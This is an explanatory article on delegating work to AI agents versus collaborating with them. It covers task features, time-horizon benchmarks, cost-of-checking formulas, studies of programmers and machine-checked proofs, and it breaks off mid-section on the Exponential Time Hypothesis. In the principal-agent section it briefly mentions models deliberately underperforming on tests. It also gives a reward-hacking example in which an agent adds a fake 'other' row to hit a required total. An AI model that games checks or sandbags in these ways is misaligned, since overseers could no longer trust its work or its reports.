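# Delegating to AI agents or working alongside them: when each makes sense and how to check delegated work

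## What delegation and collaboration with an AI agent are

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a command line or a web browser. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to "fix the bug on the payment page" will open files, run the program, change some code, run the program again, and continue until it reports that the job is finished or hits a limit. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known programming agents, and much of the evidence about how people share work with agents comes from programmers.

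People use agents in two broad ways. In delegation, a person hands an agent a task and returns to judge the result, with little or no steering in between. In collaboration, the person works with the agent interactively and makes or corrects decisions while the work is under way. Delegation frees the person's time, but they must then judge work they did not watch, so they depend on verification, which means gathering evidence that finished work meets its requirements. Collaboration takes more of the person's attention but gives them more oversight, which is the ability to notice that an agent is going wrong and to correct or stop it.

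Researchers often use "delegation" more broadly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, applies the term to any handover of a task together with authority and responsibility for it, even if the person then monitors the agent continuously. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing delegation with collaboration, because continuous monitoring takes up the time that handing off a task should free.

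### One task in both modes

In a hypothetical case, the office manager of a small charity has three spreadsheets of donations, one for each of the past three years. She wants to combine them into one list, with a row for each donor showing their total. Many donors' names are spelled several ways, and the job would take her about two hours by hand.

If she delegates, she first writes a brief, which is a set of instructions giving the task's goal, its limits and what counts as done. In it she names the three files, forbids any change to them, and defines a duplicate as two rows with the same surname and address. She also includes a final test, which is that the new list must add up to the same sum as the old files. Writing the brief takes a quarter of an hour, and then she does something else. When she comes back, she adds up the column, finds that the sum matches, and skims a few dozen rows.

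The sum would match even if the agent had merged a father and son who share a surname and an address, because the list would still include both men's donations. An error that the available checks do not reveal is a silent defect. In this case the agent would have followed the brief, and the mistake would have come from her own rule about surnames and addresses.

If she collaborates, she opens the same files with the agent and asks it to show her the rows that look like duplicates before it merges anything. The fourth pair is the father and son. She knows them, so she tells the agent to compare first names as well. Later the agent asks whether a couple who gave jointly one year and separately the next count as one donor or two. The files don't contain the answer, so she decides. The job takes more than an hour of her attention, and at the end she has a fair idea of what the list contains.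 She can still miss things, because by the sixtieth pair she is probably approving merges without reading them very closely.

### The range between the two

Most real jobs fall between these extremes. The office manager could have delegated the work with one checkpoint, a planned pause for her to inspect it. The agent would list its proposed merges, wait for her to read them, and then do the rest alone. Jobs along this range differ in who makes which decisions and how often the person checks the work. Checking more often doesn't always mean deciding more. Someone can click "yes" at every step without deciding anything, or look only twice in a day and make the two decisions on which the result depends.

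Several researchers have described this range along somewhat different axes. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish how much freedom the agent has in pursuing sub-tasks from whether the person monitors it continuously, periodically or only when triggered by some event. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, pairs autonomy, or how much freedom the AI has, with initiative, or whether it waits for human input or acts on its own. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, cite a scheme that divides oversight into four forms by when the person steps in: control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring, and review afterwards.

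Weiss adds that a person can move along the range over time, which the other schemes mostly leave out. In his account, delegation suits tasks that are well understood and self-contained, and people usually reach that understanding by first working closely with the AI, trying out instructions and noticing where its responses differ from their own judgment. They can hand over the whole task only once they have put enough of what they know into words. He also warns that offloading work reduces oversight, because people gradually start accepting output without asking how it was produced, and he recommends reviewing at least a sample of it. Weiss argues from worked examples and earlier literature and offers no measurements. He also assumes a user expert enough to recognise bad output, so his advice does not apply to novices, who may be the most tempted to delegate.

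### Older work on the same problem

Delegation to people and to machines raised these difficulties long before AI agents existed. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent (here any person who acts for another) whose motives differ from the principal's, and who may withhold information or secretly pursue other goals. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. They see reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on a stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose, as a more immediate risk. For example, an agent given the total its list must reach could add a row called "other" to make up the difference.

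Thomas Sheridan described the human role in working with autopilots and industrial robots as supervisory control, which has five stages. The supervisor plans by setting a goal, teaches the machine by turning the goal into instructions, monitors it, intervenes to revise the instructions or take over, and learns from the experience for the next plan. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and found that the scheme needed changes, partly because Sheridan's machines executed human instructions, whereas coding agents work out for themselves how to reach a goal. Their version has separate stages for waiting, reviewing output and fixing it by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is largely watching for rare faults and taking over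 when one occurs. People are poor at watching for rare events, and the skill they need for taking over fades when they seldom use it. If the same holds for AI agents, a person who delegates successfully for a year may become less able to spot an important failure.

### Features of the task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, six of which bear on how closely a person should stay involved. One of these is verifiability, which is how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. They put mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end, because an automatic check can stand in for trust in whoever did the work. Open-ended research is at the other end and calls for either a highly trusted worker or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. The donor list falls in the middle and could mislead someone checking it, because the sum takes seconds to check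 but confirming that each row is one real donor could take most of an afternoon.

Reversibility is how fully a person can undo the effects of the work, and criticality is how severe the consequences of failure would be. The framework's examples are drafting an email versus sending it, and flagging a database entry versus deleting the database. Both features affect when a person should check the work, as well as how closely. Reviewing finished work can't prevent damage that has already happened, so when an agent can take irreversible steps, the person has to intervene before then, either by withholding the means to take them or by approving them one at a time.

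Uncertainty covers ambiguity in the inputs, in the surroundings and in the chance of success. Context, which the framework calls "contextuality", is the amount and sensitivity of background that the task requires. Tomašev and colleagues worry about context mostly because an agent that needs more background sees more private data. Someone also has to write the background down. The office manager knows that the father and son are two people, but she wouldn't think to put that in a brief until she saw them merged. Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference. The framework's example is "design a compelling logo". People who ask for a logo often learn what they want by rejecting drafts, so they can't put it in a brief beforehand.

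The conceptual framework doesn't weight the features it lists or offer experimental evidence that one outweighs another, and the features can favor opposite choices within a single task. For example, a newsletter to four thousand people is easy to check before it goes out but impossible to recall afterwards. This suggests delegating the writing and keeping control of the sending, rather than choosing "delegate" or "collaborate" for the whole job.

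### Task length as a measure of ability

Delegating even a suitable task fails if the agent cannot do it. The best-known attempt to measure what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure the task's difficulty, and the agent usually needs much less time.

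METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

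where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, h the 50% horizon, and β a number that describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. An 80% horizon comes off the same curve and is always shorter; with β = 1 it would be a quarter of h. METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems make a one-hour task that somebody does a thousand times, whereas debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can be a long-horizon task in the proper sense: many dependent steps that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer.

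On 20 November 2026, METR's researchers published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline numbers from the news site The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025 on an older set of tasks, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

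The trend is better supported than the one-week horizon itself. METR has seldom measured how long people take on tasks this long. In the set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Faisal reports that human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

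Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Getting from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than getting from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

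### Why a 50% success rate is not reliability

An agent with a horizon of a week fails, by definition, on half of its attempts at tasks that take people a week. But the chance of success varies from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a second attempt helps with some failures and is useless for others, and the person usually doesn't know beforehand which kind of task they have.

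On long tasks, there is a large gap between what an AI agent can do and what it does reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 essay, a METR researcher notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but solved only four of them reliably.

METR's standard tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the answers. The human times come from people new to the task, so a "two-hour task" takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations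 for METR's own research, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, where a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

Figures from real hand-offs are rarer, but OpenAI published some in November 2026 in *Research acceleration*, a study of agents at work inside the company. Its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75%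 of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The type of task is therefore a better guide than its length when deciding whether to delegate one of these jobs.

The contrast is sharper at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data that OpenAI and Google published to estimate 80% horizons for real tasks at the two companies. According to Faisal's summary, these were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Those multiples are uncertain because the benchmark figures are themselves extrapolated through a separate index of model ability, and because some tasks that employees give agents may be impossible for anybody, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the true gap were a fifth as large, someone who relied on a benchmark horizon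 for their own work would delegate far too much without checking it.

### When a hand-off saves time

An agent that fails half the time can still be well worth using, depending on how much time its failures waste. To make this precise, suppose that doing a task by hand takes time T, writing the brief takes b, and checking the result takes v. The agent succeeds with probability p. Suppose also, for now, that the check catches every failure and that the person then does the whole task by hand.

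The person spends b + v in every case. With probability 1 − p they spend T on top. The expected time is therefore b + v + (1 − p)T, and delegation saves time when this is less than T, which simplifies to

pT > b + v

Delegation saves time on average only if p exceeds (b + v)/T. For the donor list, if T = 120 minutes, b = 15 and v = 20, the agent must succeed more than 29% of the time. If a proper check of the same work takes 90 minutes, because somebody has to go through the merged donors one by one, the agent must succeed more than 87.5% of the time. At an 80% success rate, the expected time is 59 minutes with the quick check and 129 with the slow one, which is longer than the 120 minutes the task takes without the agent.

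These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but published work uses the same structure. *GDPval* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares AI output with the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. It also calculates how long a task takes when a person tries the model once, reviews the output, and does the job personally if the output falls short. The formula is the one above, with the model's running time in place of the time for the brief. Professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and a review took 109. GPT-5 produced its output about 90 times faster than a professional, and reviewers rated that output as good as the professional's or better in about 39% of cases. After accounting for review and rework, using the model was only 1.12 times faster than working without it. Newer models succeed more often, but review time limits the gain. With a model that never failed,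 a person who still spent 109 minutes on each review would be only about 3.6 times faster than without it.

Both calculations so far assume a perfect check, and the father and son show why that is generous. Let the check catch only a share s of the failures, and let each failure that slips through cost L. A caught failure still costs T, the time to redo the work. The expected cost becomes

b + v + (1 − p)[sT + (1 − s)L]

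If the charity sends out tax receipts from the faulty list, and sorting out the complaints takes ten hours, then L = 600 minutes. With p = 0.8 and v = 20 as before, a check that catches 40% of failures gives an expected time of 117 minutes, only about three minutes less than doing the two-hour job herself. A check that catches 90% brings the expected time down to 69 minutes. At the 40% catch rate, unnoticed failures account for 72 of the 117 minutes, and the brief and the check together account for 35. If the check catches less than about 36% of failures, she would save time on average by making the list herself.

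The features of the task affect different terms in the formula. Verifiability affects v and s. Criticality and reversibility affect L, which for a deleted archive or a wrong payment may far exceed any loss of working hours. Context mostly raises b, or lowers p if the person leaves it out of the brief. Uncertainty lowers p and makes it hard to estimate. Subjectivity does not fit the formula well, since p is meaningful only if success has a fixed meaning before the work begins. People are least likely to know their own catch rate, s, because they remember the errors they found and not the ones they missed. Experiments in which researchers know where the defects are can measure it. How much checking to do, and when, requires a separate calculation.

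The formula also compares delegation only with doing the job by hand, but the office manager could instead work through the list with the agent. Suppose this would take her 75 minutes. That is slightly worse than delegating with the good check and much better than delegating with the poor one, although a fair comparison would also count whatever she overlooks while collaborating. The comparison changes again if the charity needs the list every quarter, because she can collaborate the first time, write down what she decided about fathers and sons and about couples, and have most of a brief ready for the next list.

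## How programmers divide the work with an agent

Like the office manager, programmers decide many times a day whether to delegate to an agent or work alongside it, and their tools record what they do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) draws on about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a session, a person writes a prompt, the agent works until it stops, and the person writes another. A typical session has about four of these turns.

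### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each transcript. The model classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run) and credited it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

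Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add a discount-code box to her checkout page and says that codes should expire after 30 days. She has made two planning decisions. The agent makes the execution decisions, such as how to store the codes and which files to edit. If she doesn't say whether a customer can combine two codes and the agent allows it, the agent has made a planning decision too. Some of the 30% of planning decisions that people left to Claude were probably like this one, and the person may never have learned there was a decision to make.

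Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. This doesn't show that handing over the planning causes longer runs, because some tasks may need many actions and few decisions from the person.

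With about four turns per session and ten actions per turn, most of these sessions look like collaboration with short stretches of delegation. But the study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how often people delegate whole tasks.

### Expertise and success

Claude also rated each person's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. An accountant with no Python experience would count as an expert if she could state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

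A novice's prompt typically set off five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

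Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or the person's explicit confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The standard is strict, and many sessions that missed it were at least partial successes, a level reached by 77% of novice sessions and over 90% of the others. The gap in verified success was wider in sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, where 4% of novice sessions and 15% of expert sessions met the standard.

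These success rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by people in the same broad occupational group, so experts' choice of work does not fully explain the gap. The gap is still a correlation, and the ratings for expertise and success overlap. What a person asks the agent to verify counts towards their expertise, and a passing test counts towards success. Someone who always asks the agent to run the tests could therefore score higher on both without producing better code. A session that goes badly for reasons other than lack of expertise may also make a person look like a novice, because Claude keeps correcting them.

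The transcripts also end when the session does, so Anthropic couldn't see whether people went on to use the code or threw it away. Code with a silent defect can also pass its tests. How people respond to the agent can affect the score too. Among sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

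### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then dipped somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

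Running time rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that people could already have given the agent more freedom than they did. The inference is reasonable, but running time is a poor measure of freedom, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and a stuck one can run for a long time while achieving nothing.

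At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the person turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so they were probably still paying attention.

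Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise. People who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while those who let it run have to watch it and interrupt when it goes wrong. There are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced people may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default setting pushed newcomers towards manual approval whatever they preferred. People who get through 750 sessions in a few months may also have been unusual from the start. The data don't show which way of supervising catches more mistakes. Anthropic has since made a more automatic mode the default on most plans, noting in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

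People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. So people make some planning decisions only because the agent asks, as it did about the couple on the office manager's donor list.

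### What happens when researchers assign the tool

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared how the same people did with GitHub Copilot and with OpenHands, a comparison that usage records can't provide. The participants were 20 students who regularly used Copilot and had never used a coding agent. They used Copilot mainly for code suggestions and answers to questions, and ran the code themselves. OpenHands is an agent that edits files, runs programs and debugs its own work.

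Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on two problems of the same type. The types were collecting and analysing data from the web (such as comparing the winners of *Survivor* and *American Idol*), adding a feature to existing software, and fixing a bug in it. The researchers built the tasks from problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so that a person's help might matter.

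Students solved 60% of the problems correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Since everyone used both tools in random order, this is good evidence that the tool made the difference, at least for these students and problems. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of the student's time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Including the agent's running time, the total was 27.9 minutes, about the same as with Copilot. One student complained of "just kind of sitting there" while the agent worked.

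The evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on correctness because the researchers measured time only for correct solutions. With 20 students, 25% and 60% are just 5 and 12 correct solutions. The two sets also covered different problems, because nobody solved either of the data problems with Copilot.

In the survey afterwards, 55% of the students said that they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which gave 54 students comprehension questions as well as asking for their impressions, did find lower understanding among those who used an agent. Chen's participants also tended to prefer to continue with Copilot, even though they had solved more problems with OpenHands. Some found the agent hard to control, and one asked why it had created ten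 files of more than a thousand lines each. Chen's study used models from spring 2025 and participants new to agents, and three of its four authors had ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

A newer experiment found almost the opposite pattern. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) asked 24 developers to familiarize themselves with existing code and compared two modes of Copilot, one that answers questions and one that works as an agent. The agent mode cut average completion time by 61.7% and developers' reported workload by 57.4%, but correctness did not improve significantly. The choice of problems may explain part of the difference. A better tool helps people finish more work when they often run out of time, as they did with Copilot in Chen's study, but saves them time when most would finish anyway. In both experiments, the agent reduced the effort people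 had to put in.

### When people choose for each task

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, studied what people hand over when they are free to choose. Their 73 participants were undergraduates using a web application to manage posts and user accounts, so the results concern everyday computer work, not programming. Everyone did the same 16 small tasks, such as updating a profile or deleting a post. One group had only the usual menus and forms. An "AI-first" group also had a chat assistant that could act in the application, and was told to rely on it as much as possible. A "hybrid" group had the same assistant without that instruction.

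The average task took 48.2 seconds in the menu-only group, 46.6 in the AI-first group and 51.9 in the hybrid group. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.772). The AI-first group clicked less, about six times per task compared with ten for the menu group. In the earlier formula, a T of 48 seconds leaves very little time to save. Typing "delete Maria's post about parking" and checking that the right post has gone takes about as long as finding the post and deleting it. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that take an hour.

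Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages they sent the assistant (an intraclass correlation of 0.50). Even in the AI-first group, some students used the assistant for many tasks and others hardly at all. The type of task made no significant difference. Students sent about as many messages for deletions (0.39 per task) as for looking things up (0.39), although the researchers had expected them to be more careful with deletions.

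If this holds more widely, people don't delegate less when actions are harder to undo unless something prompts them to. The evidence is thin, though, because a count of messages can't distinguish a careful request from a careless one, and deleting a post in a test application has no real consequences for a student. Dizon and colleagues suspect that people differed because some trust machines more readily than others, but they didn't measure trust.

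### The slowdown of early 2025

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed found that AI made developers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

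Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how today's agents perform. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more likely to have lasted, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

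Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew more about. In the formula, T was small because they were fast, and b was large because much of what they knew was not written down.

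Random assignment supports the claim that AI caused the slowdown, but not any particular explanation for it, because nobody randomly assigned developers to familiar or unfamiliar projects. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible factors, found evidence for five, and call that part of the analysis speculative.

The trial is also mostly about collaboration. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the developers used the agent interactively, and also summarises Kumar and colleagues' observations of 19 other Cursor users. Some of those users tried to give the agent their whole task, while others split it into parts with the agent and had it solve them one by one. The main obstacle was the agent's lack of tacit knowledge, which METR's developers had also complained about.

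METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

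METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because the trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI would help most. Random assignment makes tasks with and without AI comparable, but only among the tasks that developers submit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held some tasks back for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this problem worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

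METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but METR couldn't measure by how much. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR warns that the larger estimates may be too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

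### Faster code and slower releases

A faster agent may not help much if people can't keep up with what it produces. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined this using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The paper distinguishes "sync" agents, which a developer supervises in real time, from "async" agents, which take a task and return finished changes. This is close to the difference between collaboration and delegation, although the same tool can now often do both.

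After developers adopted AI autocomplete, they made about 40% more commits, which are saved bundles of code changes. Adding sync agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding async agents as well brought it to 180%. Releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only about 30% with all three.

These developers chose their own tools, and some may have started using an agent just as they began a busy project, which would make the agent look more productive than it is. To address this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they started using an agent, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a placebo test. These checks make this bias less likely, but they can't rule it out the way random assignment would.

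Their explanation for the small rise in releases is that people still have to do the later steps. In their model, work that an agent produces counts only if somebody reviews it:

useful output = min(a, φh)

An agent's useful output is limited by how much of it a person can review. If an agent makes 30 changes a day and a developer has two hours to review them, at four changes an hour, eight changes are useful that day and the other 22 wait. A faster agent would add to the queue without increasing the number of changes the developer can review.

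The model also gives a limit on how much faster coding can help if people's effort at the next stage stays the same. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before, and σ a measure of how easily extra code can stand in for human effort. When σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code raises the next stage's output by a factor of at most

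(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, the limit would be about 1.26, meaning that unlimited free code would raise output by about 26%. They infer σ from how the gains shrink between commits and releases, so the estimate depends on their model being right. Slow decisions about what to build could produce a similar pattern to slow review.

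### The work that remains

Park and colleagues divide this human effort into seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Each of the 19 developers in their study spent about 40 minutes with an agent on a task from their own projects, thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised it. The researchers derived the stages from the diagrams and recordings.

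The discount-code box shows how the steps fit together. A developer starts with Plan by writing down the goal, the limits and the test of success. She may revise the plan several times with the agent's help before any coding starts. The agent can work directly from the plan, so Sheridan's separate step of instructing the machine is mostly unnecessary at this point.

While the agent works, the programmer can Monitor it by reading its reasoning and watching the files change, or she can Wait. One participant planned the next task while waiting, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Many switched between the two, reading for a while, leaving, and stopping the agent if something looked wrong when they came back. If there is a fundamental problem, she goes back to Plan.

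When the agent finishes, she moves to Review. She reads the changes, runs the tests and tries out the checkout page, which turns out to accept two codes at once. One participant said that a plan can never hold all of their intent, and that the agent's guesses show up only at this stage. She can then Teach, telling the agent what to change and monitoring or waiting again. If the correction is small, she may make a Manual Fix instead. Either way, she returns to Review. Finally, she may Update Assets by adding "one code per order" to a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of later tasks. This optional stage is the only one that reduces the work on the next task.

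Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit threads in which developers discuss supervising agents. In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 relevant passages. Review was the largest category, with 366 passages, compared with 73 for Monitor and 40 for Manual Fix. These counts measure what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time, but they are consistent with review being a large part of the job.

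Many of these developers planned in more detail to save effort later. One wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could edit, what it must not touch and the expected behaviour. Others had the agent ask them about missing details, or had one model write the plan and another criticise it. Some reported that a good plan let agents run for days without interruption. Nobody tested this against a control group, and agents might have done well anyway on tasks that are easy to plan in detail. Corrections also had a drawback, because over a long session the agent could start building on its earlier assumptions and drift from the original request.

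Some developers stayed involved even when they could have delegated, because they wanted to keep understanding their own software. They read the code as the agent wrote it, or wrote the difficult parts themselves.

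## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

Reviewing an agent's work can take up much of the time that delegation saves, but in mathematics a program can do most of the reviewing. An agent can spend days on a proof that nobody has time to read, and the program can then confirm every step. A person still has to check that the statement the agent proved is the intended one.

### What a proof checker does

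Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and rely on colleagues to notice mistakes. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the result as a "trust bottleneck", because nobody can personally check everything they build on. In Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, people or agents can write theorems and proofs as code. Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and the axioms, which are the basic assumptions of mathematics. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

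Take the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, in a version adapted from de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026), it looks like this:

```
def isOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem square_odd (n : Nat) : isOdd n → isOdd (n * n)
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if there is a natural number k with n = 2k + 1. The second line states the theorem, with the arrow meaning "implies", and the proof would come after it. In a proof by hand, n = 2k + 1 gives n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which has the form the definition requires. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the definition and the theorem, however long the agent's proof is.

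The checking time v in the earlier delegation formula shrinks to the time it takes to read the statement, and the catch rate s for faulty proofs is close to 1. Failed attempts take almost none of the person's time, because Lean rejects them automatically and the agent can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts would produce a proof about 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent may fail at some theorems however often it tries. Still, delegating a proof can make sense at a success rate that would be far too low for the donor list.

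### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether many small conditions can all be met at once. For example, a host planning a dinner might have conditions that each involve three people, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cara stays away", and need to know whether any guest list meets them all. With n people there are 2^n possible lists, so each extra person doubles the number to try.

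Computer scientists had found faster methods than trying every list. The best took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracked the record in August 2026. For 100 people, that is roughly 400 billion steps instead of 10^30. But 1.307^n equals 2^(0.386n), so the exponent still grows in proportion to n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers used it, or a stronger version, in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard too.

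On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Both proofs are correct. Both papers describe an algorithm with a running time of about

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

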